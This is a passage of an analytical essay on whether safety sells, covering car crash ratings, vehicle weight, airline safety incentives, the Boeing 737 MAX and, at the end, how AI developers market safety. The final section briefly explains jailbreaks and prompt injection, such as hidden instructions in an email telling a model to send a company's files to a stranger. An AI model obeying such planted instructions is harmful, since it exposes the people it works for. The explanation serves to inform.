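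A third kind of evidence is which crash ratings people look up. In *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages*, a paper for the 2017 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, Brumbelow counted 2015 visits to the rating pages of 160 models. A model with twice the sales of another got only about 27% more visits. Volvo's pages got 180% more visits than this relationship would predict from its sales, the largest excess of any brand. Its S60 ranked 11th in visits and 114th in sales.

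This fits with Volvo attracting people who care about safety, but it might be bad for the company because, as Brumbelow points out, many of the visitors could be people who look up Volvo's ratings and then buy something else. Some may already own the car. Cars that lost their award had 16% fewer visits five weeks after the announcement, but a better grade on a particular test did not consistently increase visits.

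### Did a crash test kill the Rover 100?

Euro NCAP released its first crash test results in February 1997, for seven small cars that all met the legal standard. The only crash test the law required at the time was a frontal one at 30 mph. It used no dummies, a car passed or failed on how far its steering wheel moved, and nobody published the result.

The Rover 100 earned one star out of four. In the frontal test, the driver's door split apart, the windshield pillar moved back 488 mm, and the steering wheel moved 312 mm toward the dummy, according to Euro NCAP (1997). Testers needed tools to open the door afterward. Rover could legally have sold the car unchanged until 2003 but withdrew it within six months. The AA calls the withdrawal a direct result of the test, and evo says sales "tanked".

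Neither gives any sales figures, and the AA is hardly neutral, as a founder of Euro NCAP. The Rover 100's age is an obvious rival explanation. The car was a renamed Metro, a 1980 design, so it was probably losing buyers to newer cars anyway, and strengthening a 17-year-old body would not have been worth much spending.

The other cars' scores give this explanation some support. Rivals from Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault earned only two stars and stayed on sale. Euro NCAP wrote that the Rover would reach two stars "with a little improvement". If the one-star rating ended the Rover's sales, buyers were either very sensitive to a small difference or reacting to something else.

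They may have been reacting to the pictures. Edmund King, the AA's president, said he felt sick when he first saw the wrecked car, and that his wife later ruled out a childminder because she drove one. He also remembered police officers refusing to drive the model. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest the crash hurt the Rover's reputation more than the star rating did. The test probably hastened the end of a car that didn't have many years left. Monthly sales from before and after February 1997 would show how much the test mattered.

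Carmakers initially attacked the tests, saying that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that a four-star car was impossible. Five months later, the Volvo S40 earned four stars.

Five months is too short to develop a new car, so Volvo had probably built most of this protection into the S40 before Euro NCAP published anything. The rating let Volvo prove safety claims that it could previously only advertise. But a published test also shows rivals what they have to match. Renault was disappointed with three stars for its Laguna and made safety a priority. Its new Megane earned four, and when Euro NCAP added a fifth star, the second-generation Laguna was the first car to get it. A company without Volvo's history could now build a reputation for safety within a few years.

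### What drivers say and what they know

Surveys probably overstate buyers' interest in safety. McCartt and Wells, who worked for IIHS, interviewed 928 American drivers in February 2010. When drivers had to name factors in choosing a new car themselves, only 21% mentioned safety, and twice as many mentioned fuel economy. When interviewers then read out a list of factors, 86% called safety very important.

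Of the drivers surveyed, 78% remembered seeing some information about crash ratings, but only 14% said they knew the rating of the car they were driving. When the interviewers asked this group for the rating, 34% answered correctly and 14% incorrectly. The researchers couldn't check the rest, often because the answer didn't match any rating system. So about 5% of all the drivers surveyed gave a rating that the researchers could confirm. If the unchecked answers were right as often as the checked ones, the figure would be about 10%.

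This is a slightly unfair test of whether ratings influence buyers. Someone might study the ratings, buy a safe car and forget the grade within a year, and some of these drivers presumably bought their cars used or did not choose them. But other evidence also suggests that concern for safety does not reliably lead people to buy safer cars. In a national survey of about 130,000 households, Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between having children and owning a car with an IIHS award, though parents might be expected to take crash ratings especially seriously.

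Ratings can work even if most buyers ignore them. A carmaker gains sales by winning over undecided buyers, and if a minority of them care about an award, redesigning the car to earn it can be worthwhile. An 11% increase in demand is only about one extra sale for every nine existing ones.

Carmakers behaved as if ratings mattered. After IIHS introduced the small overlap test, they redesigned the structure of 97 models for the American market, and by 2016 three quarters of them had a good rating. IIHS later found that the passenger's side had often not improved as much. Liu and colleagues also found that a newly redesigned model had a 14% chance of gaining an award it had not held the year before, compared with 3% for other models. This suggests that much of the cost of better protection is in development, which a company pays for once and recovers over several years of sales.

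### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

People in cars with better ratings die less often. IIHS (2025) gives figures for drivers of cars with good ratings, compared with drivers of cars with poor ones:

| Test | Lower risk of death with a good rating |
|---|---|
| Original side test | 70% in a crash on the driver's side |
| Original moderate overlap test | 46% in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle |
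| Driver-side small overlap test | 12% in any frontal crash |

Some of the difference may be due to the drivers. A cautious person is more likely to buy a car with a good rating and less likely to crash it at high speed. Liu and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing cars with and without awards that had similar underlying crash measurements. The cars should have been about equally protective, but drivers of the ones with awards were about 22% less likely to die, apparently because of their own habits. The comparisons are not exactly alike, but an effect of that size could account for all of the 12% difference in the table, though not the 70% difference.

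The crash measurements also predicted deaths after Liu and colleagues allowed for the award, the age of the car and changes in road conditions. Fewer drivers died in newer designs than in older ones. But after accounting for the front and side test measurements, the researchers found no statistical evidence that newer designs protected drivers better in ways those tests did not measure.

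## What crash ratings left out: untested failures and people outside the car

If newer cars are safer mainly in the ways that testers measure, carmakers may be designing for the tests. IIHS found a simple way to check this with its small overlap test. The test had always struck the driver's side, so nobody had graded how well the same cars protected the front passenger.

### The passenger's side

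For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers chose seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side. They repeated the 40 mph test with the barrier on the right and gave each car a provisional grade:

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
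| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The crash pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened, so a real passenger might have fallen out. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that these two cars had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but still held up much better on the driver's. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker metal there, which nobody could see.

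Some lower grades had causes other than a weaker structure. The Encore's structure was practically identical on both sides, but the car lost its good grade because a dummy's head slid between two airbags. In any car, the supports that the steering wheel and pedals need also happen to brace the driver's side.

Carmakers that fixed the driver's side first were not necessarily being cynical. IIHS had encouraged them to do so if it let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

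The best evidence that testing made the difference is that the CR-V and the RAV4 both did well enough for a good rating when IIHS ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only the driver's side. The RAV4 protected both front seats in the moderate overlap test but only the driver's seat in the small overlap test.

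Buyers' selfishness can't explain this gap, because the person in the passenger seat is usually a relative or friend of the driver. Most buyers would presumably have wanted equal protection for both, but they had no way of knowing that they weren't getting it.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and made an acceptable grade a condition of its top award for 2018. According to IIHS's *On the right side* (2017), 10 of the first 13 cars earned a good rating, one was acceptable and two were marginal. Many of the cars already had better passenger airbags, which suggests that some carmakers started work as soon as IIHS said it was considering the change. These were midsize cars and the earlier group were small SUVs, so the two sets of results aren't a direct before-and-after comparison.

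The RAV4 is a fairer comparison. IIHS's *2019 Toyota RAV4* gives the redesigned model a good rating on the passenger's side, where nothing moved more than 6 cm into the cabin. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by March 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. Carmakers evidently knew how to protect passengers and did so within a few years of being graded on it.

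### A broken seat and four stars

Testers can also discover a serious fault and have no way to include it in the score. During Euro NCAP's 2025 frontal crash test of the MG 3, a small hatchback, the latch holding the driver's seat failed and the seat twisted, which increased the forces on the dummy's right leg. Euro NCAP had tested hundreds of models since 1997 and had never seen this happen.

The car kept its four stars. Euro NCAP's *MG 3 receives four stars* (2025) explains that the scoring rules had no deduction for this kind of component failure. Euro NCAP did rate the leg protection as poor, but the car made up for it in other areas, including crash avoidance. MG had recently added driver-assistance features in that area after a three-star result from Euro NCAP's Australasian sister organization.

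Euro NCAP took the unusual step of advising people to consider other cars, and promised to review its rules. MG at first blamed the testers for not latching the seat properly. It then agreed to change the latch and the driver's airbag in new cars, but not in those it had already sold. Euro NCAP passed its findings to the authority that had approved the car, which could consider a recall.

The full report covered the seat, but a buyer who looked only at the star rating, which dealers put in their advertisements, would have seen a respectable car.

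### Pedestrians had a rating too

Euro NCAP measured pedestrian protection from the beginning. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) reports that none of the seven cars in the first round earned more than two stars for it. The Rover 100, which Rover withdrew within months of its one-star rating for protecting occupants, earned two stars for pedestrian protection, according to Euro NCAP's *Rover 100 20th anniversary crash test*. Its pedestrian rating was therefore as high as any other car's in that round.

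The occupant and pedestrian scores then diverged. The Auto Channel (2008) reported that 97% of the 34 models Euro NCAP tested in one year, about a decade after the first round, earned four or five stars for adult occupants. In the batch it covered, four of five cars had the maximum five stars for occupants, but none had more than two for pedestrians. Low pedestrian scores were also common more broadly. Slides by Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP show that, excluding pickups and vans, 67% of the cars it tested in 2007 and 2008 scored only two pedestrian stars.

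Buyers could compare pedestrian scores as easily as occupant ratings, so pedestrian protection was no longer a credence quality. It was still an externality, though, and publishing the score for ten years did little to make carmakers compete on it.

The European Union also adopted a directive on pedestrian protection in 2003. From October 2005, new types of car had to pass tests in which a laboratory fires dummy heads at the hood and dummy legs at the bumper. The tests may have eliminated some of the worst designs, but carmakers gained no legal benefit from exceeding the pass mark, and most cars still had two stars two or three years later.

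### One rating instead of three

In February 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate star ratings for adults, children and pedestrians with a single rating covering all three, plus a new category for safety technology such as stability control (Euro NCAP, *New rating to play starring role in improving car safety*, 2009). Euro NCAP's main reason, according to its design paper, was that one rating would be the simplest and clearest advice for consumers (Euro NCAP, 2008). The change also meant that a carmaker could no longer advertise five stars for occupants and leave out the pedestrian rating.

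Euro NCAP set a minimum for each category, so a car with superb airbags could not make up for a hard hood, as it could have under a simple average. *Euro NCAP launches new car safety rating scheme* (2009), from the British motor industry's trade body, SMMT, explains that a car falling short in any category could lose stars overall.

In 2009, a car needed only 25% of the available pedestrian points to qualify for five stars. After generally poor results, Euro NCAP raised this minimum to 40% for 2010, according to CarAdvice's *Euro NCAP announces top five safest cars of 2009*. Parkers, a British car guide, named three new five-star cars that would have received four stars under the stricter rule: the Peugeot 5008, the Citroën DS3 and the Chevrolet Cruze.

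On the old scale, where 10 to 18 points out of 36 earned two stars for pedestrian protection, a score of 25% (9 points) would have earned one star and 40% would have earned two. In 2012 the requirement for a top rating reached 60%, equivalent to three stars, which at most a third of the cars tested in 2007 and 2008 had achieved.

Euro NCAP (2010) said that carmakers were already giving pedestrian protection much more attention in the first year of the new system. The EU also tightened its law in 2009, so the rating shouldn't get credit for all of the improvement. But the rating probably explains why carmakers went beyond the legal minimum, since the law gave them no reason to.

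### The American pedestrian test

The United States took much longer. NHTSA proposed a pedestrian test for its ratings in 2023. The proposal largely borrowed Euro NCAP's methods, which simulate a car hitting a pedestrian at 25 mph. But NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) describes a plan to identify cars that meet a minimum standard, whereas Euro NCAP compares cars with one another.

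NHTSA meant to start with 2026 models. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked for a delay of at least a year, partly because NHTSA had not yet published its test procedures. It also complained that a pass-or-fail result wouldn't help buyers tell cars apart or reward gradual improvements. That criticism is reasonable, even though it came from an industry asking for more time. In its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), NHTSA accepted that comparative ratings would have benefits, but it kept the pass mark and granted the delay.

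NHTSA published its first pedestrian test results on September 18, 2026. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* says that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. A yellow box on each model's page shows whether the model passed, failed, has a result pending, or had no result submitted by its manufacturer. NHTSA awards its stars for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers, so a car that fails the pedestrian test can keep all its stars. Euro NCAP abandoned a similar arrangement in 2009.

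NHTSA expects the pass mark to work because similar ones have worked before. About 6% of vehicles met its standard for forward collision warnings when it began recommending them in 2011, and 92% did by 2023. For one form of automatic braking, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. But both features help the car's buyer avoid a crash, while a softer hood protects pedestrians, so the precedent is weaker than it looks. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* counts 7,080 pedestrians killed in the United States in 2024, so many people could benefit.

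### What a heavier car does to everyone else

When two vehicles collide, the heavier one usually protects its occupants better and does more damage to the other, so the weight that makes a buyer safer can also put other people in more danger.

White (2002), in *The “Arms Race” on American Roads*, illustrates the problem with an invented town that has ten two-car crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both cars are light, $10 if both are heavy, and $25 if they are mismatched. When every car is light, crashes cost the town $150 a year. As drivers switch to heavy cars, the total rises to $190 when 40% of cars are heavy, then falls to $100 when all of them are. Each driver has a reason to switch whatever the others do. But everyone ends up better off only if everyone can switch to a heavy car, which pedestrians and cyclists can't do.

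The published version of White's *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004) estimates that for every million light trucks (including SUVs and pickups) that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more people outside the trucks die each year. For each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve others.

The direction of this result is more certain than the ratio. White's 2002 version put the ratio at 2.6 for pickups and vans but 0.44 for SUVs, meaning that SUVs prevented more deaths among their own occupants than they caused among other people. The SUV figure relied on a sample with 16 fatal two-vehicle crashes, so it could easily be wrong.

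Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) found in *Pounds That Kill* that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50%, controlling for the weight of the victim's own car. They valued the total harm to others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a gasoline tax of 97 cents a gallon.

Anderson and Auffhammer's working paper *Pounds that Kill* (2011) tests whether the danger comes from a vehicle's weight or from aggressive drivers choosing heavy vehicles. It looks at collisions between two vehicles of the same weight. These collisions were no deadlier when both vehicles were heavy, as they would have been if people in heavy vehicles crashed more violently.

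Insurance premiums don't make owners pay the full cost of this danger. A driver is generally liable only for negligence, and a heavy truck is more dangerous to others even when driven carefully. Required coverage is also far too low. As of 2010, 44 states required $25,000 or less for each person injured, while the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million. An insurer paying the minimum would cover less than 0.5% of that loss. The insurers who fund IIHS therefore bear much less than the full cost when their customers kill strangers.

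Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, estimated that a light truck imposes $2,444 in accident costs on other people over its lifetime, in 2006 dollars. That is modest compared with the vehicle's price, and buyers could probably afford it, but they don't have to pay it.

### Heavy vehicles have become less dangerous to cars

More recent research suggests that buyers of the heaviest vehicles now get very little in return for the danger they impose. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) compares the effect of an extra 500 pounds on vehicles above and below the average weight of 4,000 pounds. These are the changes in driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year:

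| Adding 500 pounds to | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of cars it hits |
|---|---|---|
| A car below average weight | 17 fewer | Up to 1 more |
| A pickup above average weight | Up to 1 fewer | 7 more |

Adding some weight to a small car therefore makes people in cars safer overall, while adding weight to a pickup makes them less safe. According to an analysis by *The Economist*, summarized in SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans' lives in danger* (2024), the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks took more than a dozen lives in other vehicles for every life they saved.

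But IIHS also found a large improvement. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV weighing over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22, the difference had fallen to 20%. Pickups improved less, from two and a half times as deadly as cars to a little under twice.

IIHS gives most of the credit to a voluntary agreement it helped arrange. SUVs and pickups used to ride up over a car's crumple zone because the parts designed to absorb the force sat at different heights. From 2009, carmakers aligned the front ends of their larger vehicles with those of cars. They also made cars stronger and added side airbags, which protected their own buyers.

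Hardly anyone chooses an SUV for the height of its crumple zone, so customer demand can't have driven the redesign. The agreement still worked, probably because no company had to pay for the change while its rivals avoided the expense. Most big carmakers also sell both cars and SUVs, so some of the people the redesign protected were their own customers.

### When protecting strangers did sell

Automatic emergency braking seems at first to contradict the idea that buyers pay little for other people's safety. It detects an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't, and almost all new American cars have it. In IIHS tests of the 2019 RAV4 driving at 25 mph, the system stopped the car before it hit an adult or child dummy crossing the road. In a test at 37 mph with an adult dummy standing near the edge of the lane, facing away from the car, the system cut the car's speed by 23 mph.

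The same system also stops the car from running into the back of a truck, which spares the buyer an injury or a repair bill. Once a car has the sensors and brakes for this, adding pedestrian detection costs much less than starting from scratch, so buyers who want the system for their own benefit get pedestrian protection almost as a by-product.

Buyer demand wasn't the only reason automatic braking spread, either. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) found that it spread faster after carmakers jointly promised to fit it as standard. Pedestrian protection that comes as a by-product of protecting buyers is also less reliable where the two groups' needs differ. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying a stricter braking requirement for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by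 Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to current systems still struggling at high speed and in low light. Most American pedestrian deaths happen after dark.

Volvo's pedestrian airbag, introduced on the V40 hatchback in 2012, is a harder case because it protects no one inside the car. When sensors in the bumper detect a leg, the rear of the hood lifts and an airbag inflates over the base of the windshield and its pillars, the hardest places for a head to land. The V40 scored 88% for pedestrian protection, well above the 60% needed for five stars.

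A company interested only in its star rating would have stopped well short of 88%, so Volvo's reputation, or its engineers' convictions, probably did lead to some extra protection for people outside the car. Volvo could also advertise the airbag as a world first. But only a few other models, such as the Land Rover Discovery Sport, adopted a similar one. Rivals could reach the required score more cheaply with softer or pop-up hoods, and most apparently didn't expect going further to increase sales.

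Tying pedestrian safety to something buyers wanted for themselves made it profitable for ordinary carmakers. IIHS now does this too. Its criteria for its top 2026 award require automatic braking that comes as standard and earns a good rating in the pedestrian test. For the invented car model described earlier, an award was worth $22 million a year. If that model fails the pedestrian test, its maker loses all of that money, even if no customer cares about pedestrians. The testers decide how much of the buyers' money goes toward protecting other people, and they can raise the amount by changing the requirements.

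Testers can use the same method for weight and stiffness. Since 2020, Euro NCAP has deducted points from cars that would do too much damage to the car they hit, but American ratings have no such penalty. The share of new pickups weighing over 4,000 pounds rose from 91% in 2011–16 to 97% in 2017–22.

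## Why airlines pay for safety but do not advertise it

Carmakers improved fastest on the safety features that testers graded and dealers could advertise. Airlines seldom mention safety in their advertisements, and Savage notes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that most mainstream American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Yet flying is the safest way to travel. UCLA quotes an estimate by Barnett and Torra that the worldwide risk of death was 1 in 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022. Airlines evidently spend heavily on safety even though they have no safety brand to help them recoup the expense.

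### The unwritten rules of airline advertising

The historian Richard Popp studied how American advertisers dealt with the fear of flying between the 1920s and the 1970s. According to his article *Commercial pacification*, airlines kept adding seats and had to recruit new passengers, many of whom were afraid. Advertisers treated this fear as a marketing problem and tended to regard it as feminine or as a sign of immaturity.

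Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, reports Popp's finding that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against using pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Gioino thinks Anthropic, which ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house, should have followed similar rules.

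When one airline seemed to advertise its safety in the late 1930s, a rival responded with its own ad. Time's *Transport Low Level* reported at the time that American Airlines had advertised a "Low-Level Airway" to California with an average altitude of 1,101 feet. United's president, W. A. Patterson, took this as a claim that American was safer. He bought space in the Chicago Tribune to reply that United flew over fewer miles of mountains and that the highest point on its route was lower.

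His second claim depended on how wide he drew the route. A United plane had crashed that October near a 12,473-foot peak about 24 miles from the center of the route. That was just inside the government's 50-mile-wide airway but outside Patterson's narrower one. The two presidents then had dinner, and American seemed likely to return to advertising speed, comfort and hostesses.

Time explained that airlines avoided advertising safety because a customer who hears that one airline takes needless risks may take a train instead of another airline. GM executives had a similar worry about Ford's safety campaign in 1956, but the worry made more sense for airlines, because few American drivers could easily give up their cars.

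Flying also frightens people in a way that driving doesn't. Savage describes a 1978 study in which people rated 30 common risks. Commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles, because people assumed a crash would kill them and they could do nothing about it. A nervous passenger can only decide not to fly, whereas a driver who worries about crashing can buy a Volvo and slow down.

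### Pan Am and Lockerbie

In another account, *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, Linshi (2015) writes that airlines often mentioned safety in their advertising from the 1920s until the late 1980s, when Pan Am ran reassuring advertisements amid terrorist threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people aboard and 11 on the ground. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, told Linshi that Pan Am had been advertising itself as the safest and most secure airline, and that the bombing convinced other airlines to stop making such claims.

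Winn was recalling events from 26 years earlier. Gioino relies on him too, so the two articles count as one source. The two histories are compatible if airlines used to praise the safety of flying in general but avoided comparisons and frightening pictures. But the taboo on comparisons was already about fifty years old at the time of the Lockerbie bombing, so the bombing can't have created it.

Reports from the 1980s confirm that Pan Am saw security as a selling point. In April 1986 it wanted to add a $5 security surcharge to transatlantic fares. One of its executives said he believed travelers would not be scared away from airlines with strong security programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$5 on Transatlantic Flights*. After the bombing, government investigators found that Pan Am had broken rules on screening passengers and baggage, though the violations were not thought to have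 contributed to the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

A television docudrama later made a more serious accusation. The Holmes Report's *TV Docudrama Reopens Pan Am's Wounds* (1991) describes a scene in which a character learns that the surcharge is going into general corporate funds because the company is short of money. Pan Am's head of communications accused the film of "a reckless disregard for the truth". A docudrama is poor evidence of what Pan Am did with the money. But passengers who paid the $5 had no way of checking whether Pan Am spent it on security, and a company in financial trouble would have been tempted to use it for something else.

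After the Lockerbie bombing, Congress took much of the decision about security away from airlines. A 1990 law put a presidential commission's security recommendations into effect, according to *Aviation Security*, a page by the group Victims of Pan Am Flight 103.

### What a crash costs an airline

An airline has a reason to prevent crashes even if no passenger ever compares safety records. Savage expresses an airline's expected safety cost for one flight as:

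e(S) + (1 − S) × D

S is the chance that the flight avoids a crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash would cost it, including the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost customers. Each improvement in S costs more than the last. The airline's total cost is lowest when another dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of expected crash costs.

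Suppose a crash costs the airline $500 million and society as a whole, including the airline, $2 billion (both figures are invented). A measure that lowers the chance of a crash on each flight by one in 10 million is then worth $50 per flight to the airline and $200 to society. Because of this externality, the airline spends too little on safety.

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Borenstein and Zimmerman point out that insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs from a crash, but not its loss of customers. They looked at whether passengers stayed away after US crashes between 1960 and 1985, and found little or no effect before the government deregulated the industry in 1978 and only weak signs of one afterward. Savage puts the drop at 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, but adds that airlines may have cut fares after a crash, which would hide some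 of the reaction. The airline's stock market value fell by about $4.5 million on average, which was small compared with the total cost of the accident to society.

Passengers elsewhere have reacted more strongly. In Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash, according to a study by Wong and Yeh that Savage cites. Its rivals also temporarily lost 5%.

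Other research also finds that a crash can hurt companies that had nothing to do with it:

- Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, compared the share prices of other airlines according to how directly they competed with the one that crashed. They found signs that some passengers switched to direct competitors while others flew less.
- Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths but fell after large disasters.
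- *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, a study of US crashes from 1984 to 1997, found that when a large airline crashed, other large airlines gained no passengers from it and small airlines lost some.
- Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, found that engine makers' shares fell by an average of 1.64% in a day, whether or not the engine was at fault.

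If a bad enough crash drives customers away from every airline, each airline has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be safe. A law that applies to all airlines can make those rivals safer, which an advertisement can't do.

### Do profitable airlines have fewer accidents?

Airlines also need money to spend on safety, and it doesn't have to come from customers who care about safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether profits affect accident rates, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events, treats the expected number of accidents as departures multiplied by an accident rate that can vary with the airline's finances and operating conditions. She measured profitability by the previous year's operating margin, so that the cost of the accidents being counted could not have lowered it.

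An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is fairly imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the high profits and the low accident rates.

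The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may leave them less freedom to cut back.

Later studies partly support this. Savage reports that Raghavan and Rhoades found much the same pattern among 30 US airlines between 1980 and 2002. But a study of 120 Canadian airlines found that small airlines with higher margins had more accidents, while those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. A high margin can mean that an airline has money for maintenance, or that it has been saving money by skipping maintenance.

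Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent performance. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The greatest concern would then be airlines close to their goal, where a small saving could decide whether they reach it, although Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to do so. If Madsen is right, Rose's finding that more profit means fewer accidents is too simple.

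### How regulation spreads the cost

Regulators must certify both an aircraft's design and the airline that flies it before it can carry passengers. All airlines have to meet the same minimum standards for training and maintenance, so a careful airline doesn't lose customers to a rival that saves money by ignoring those standards. Passengers pay for this safety through their fares, whether or not they think about it.

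This works only among companies that have to follow the same rules. When the FAA tightened security in 1986, industry officials complained privately to the Los Angeles Times that the cost would put American airlines at a disadvantage, because foreign competitors were exempt.

Crash investigations spread knowledge in a similar way. Government investigators publish the causes, so every airline can fix a fault that killed a rival's passengers. Volvo's accident researchers did comparable work for decades, but mainly for Volvo.

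Mandatory incident reporting is supposed to reveal problems before anyone dies, but it is less reliable than accident records. Airlines can hardly hide an accident that kills someone or badly damages an aircraft, but an "incident" is any event that might have been dangerous, so they have some discretion over what to report. Rose found that international flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, even though they had more accidents. She thought underreporting was probably at least part of the reason.

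### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of this system because its buyers were airlines, which know far more about aircraft than drivers know about cars. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

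The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each plane had two, and Boeing sold an optional cockpit indicator that displayed their readings. Boeing also meant to give every plane a warning light for when the sensors disagreed. But because of a software error, the warning worked only on planes whose owners had bought the indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and put off the repair. Most airlines had not bought the indicator, including the two whose planes crashed.

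The indicator was a visible safety feature sold as a paid option. Most airlines, though expert buyers, turned it down, as most of Ford's customers had turned down seat belts. The warning might not have saved either plane, but Indonesian investigators concluded that it could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor before the last flight.

MCAS was a much bigger danger, and airlines had no chance to judge it. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's permission, so most pilots learned of it only after the first crash. Airlines could, however, see the cost of training. Congressional investigators found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training for pilots. The promise gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to make the new plane seem as much like the old one as possible.

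Certification should have caught the problem, but the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Regulators grounded the plane around the world for 20 months or more. Before letting it fly again, the FAA made Boeing change MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

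By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding of the 737 MAX to cost it more than $18 billion, mainly in compensation to airlines and extra production costs. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. About 70% was for airlines and $500 million was for the families of the dead. Seasonax's *Boeing and Airplane Accidents* finds that Boeing's shares fall further, and for longer, after accidents caused by design faults than after other accidents, but Seasonax sells stock market analysis and is not a strong source.

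Most of Boeing's bill therefore came from its own customers, who had contracts and aircraft they couldn't use. The bill was far larger than the stock market losses that Borenstein and Zimmerman measured for airlines, but it came too late to prevent the crashes. It also depended on investigators tracing two similar crashes to one system. After the first crash, Boeing could still suggest that the airline's maintenance and pilots were to blame.

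Airlines and aircraft makers can spend heavily on safety without advertising it, as long as regulators hold their rivals to the same standard and a failure is expensive and easy to trace. Frontier AI developers face much lighter rules. The disasters that catastrophic-risk research is meant to prevent have also not happened yet, so regulators can't learn from a series of smaller disasters, as they did with aircraft.

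## What AI developers sell as safety and whether buyers pay for it

AI developers promote safety on the pages where they sell to businesses, while airlines leave it out of their advertising. The developers use the word to cover fewer invented facts, resistance to manipulation, data protection, predictable refusals and careful release, most of which protect the buyer.

### What the sales pages promise

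Accuracy is one of the oldest promises AI developers have made about safety. Dario Amodei said at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington that Anthropic could make its models "safe, secure, reliable, lower hallucinations", according to CIO Dive. In 2025 Anthropic advertised "very low hallucination rates" in its developer documentation and recommended Claude to industries that handle a lot of sensitive data.

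Resistance to manipulation covers two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read, such as an instruction to send a company's files to a stranger. Prompt injection threatens the buyer directly. A jailbreak may only embarrass the buyer, as when a member of the public makes a bank's chatbot swear, or it may endanger other people, as when a user wants help with a weapon. In a 2025 sales sheet, Anthropic cited research suggesting that Claude is "more resistant to jailbreaks" than other leading models, and presented this as protection for business systems.

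Data protection is easier to write into a contract. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions*, a sales page from August 2026, promises not to train models on customers' prompts, data or results by default, and describes the product as "made to pass security review". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make their business customers similar promises about training.

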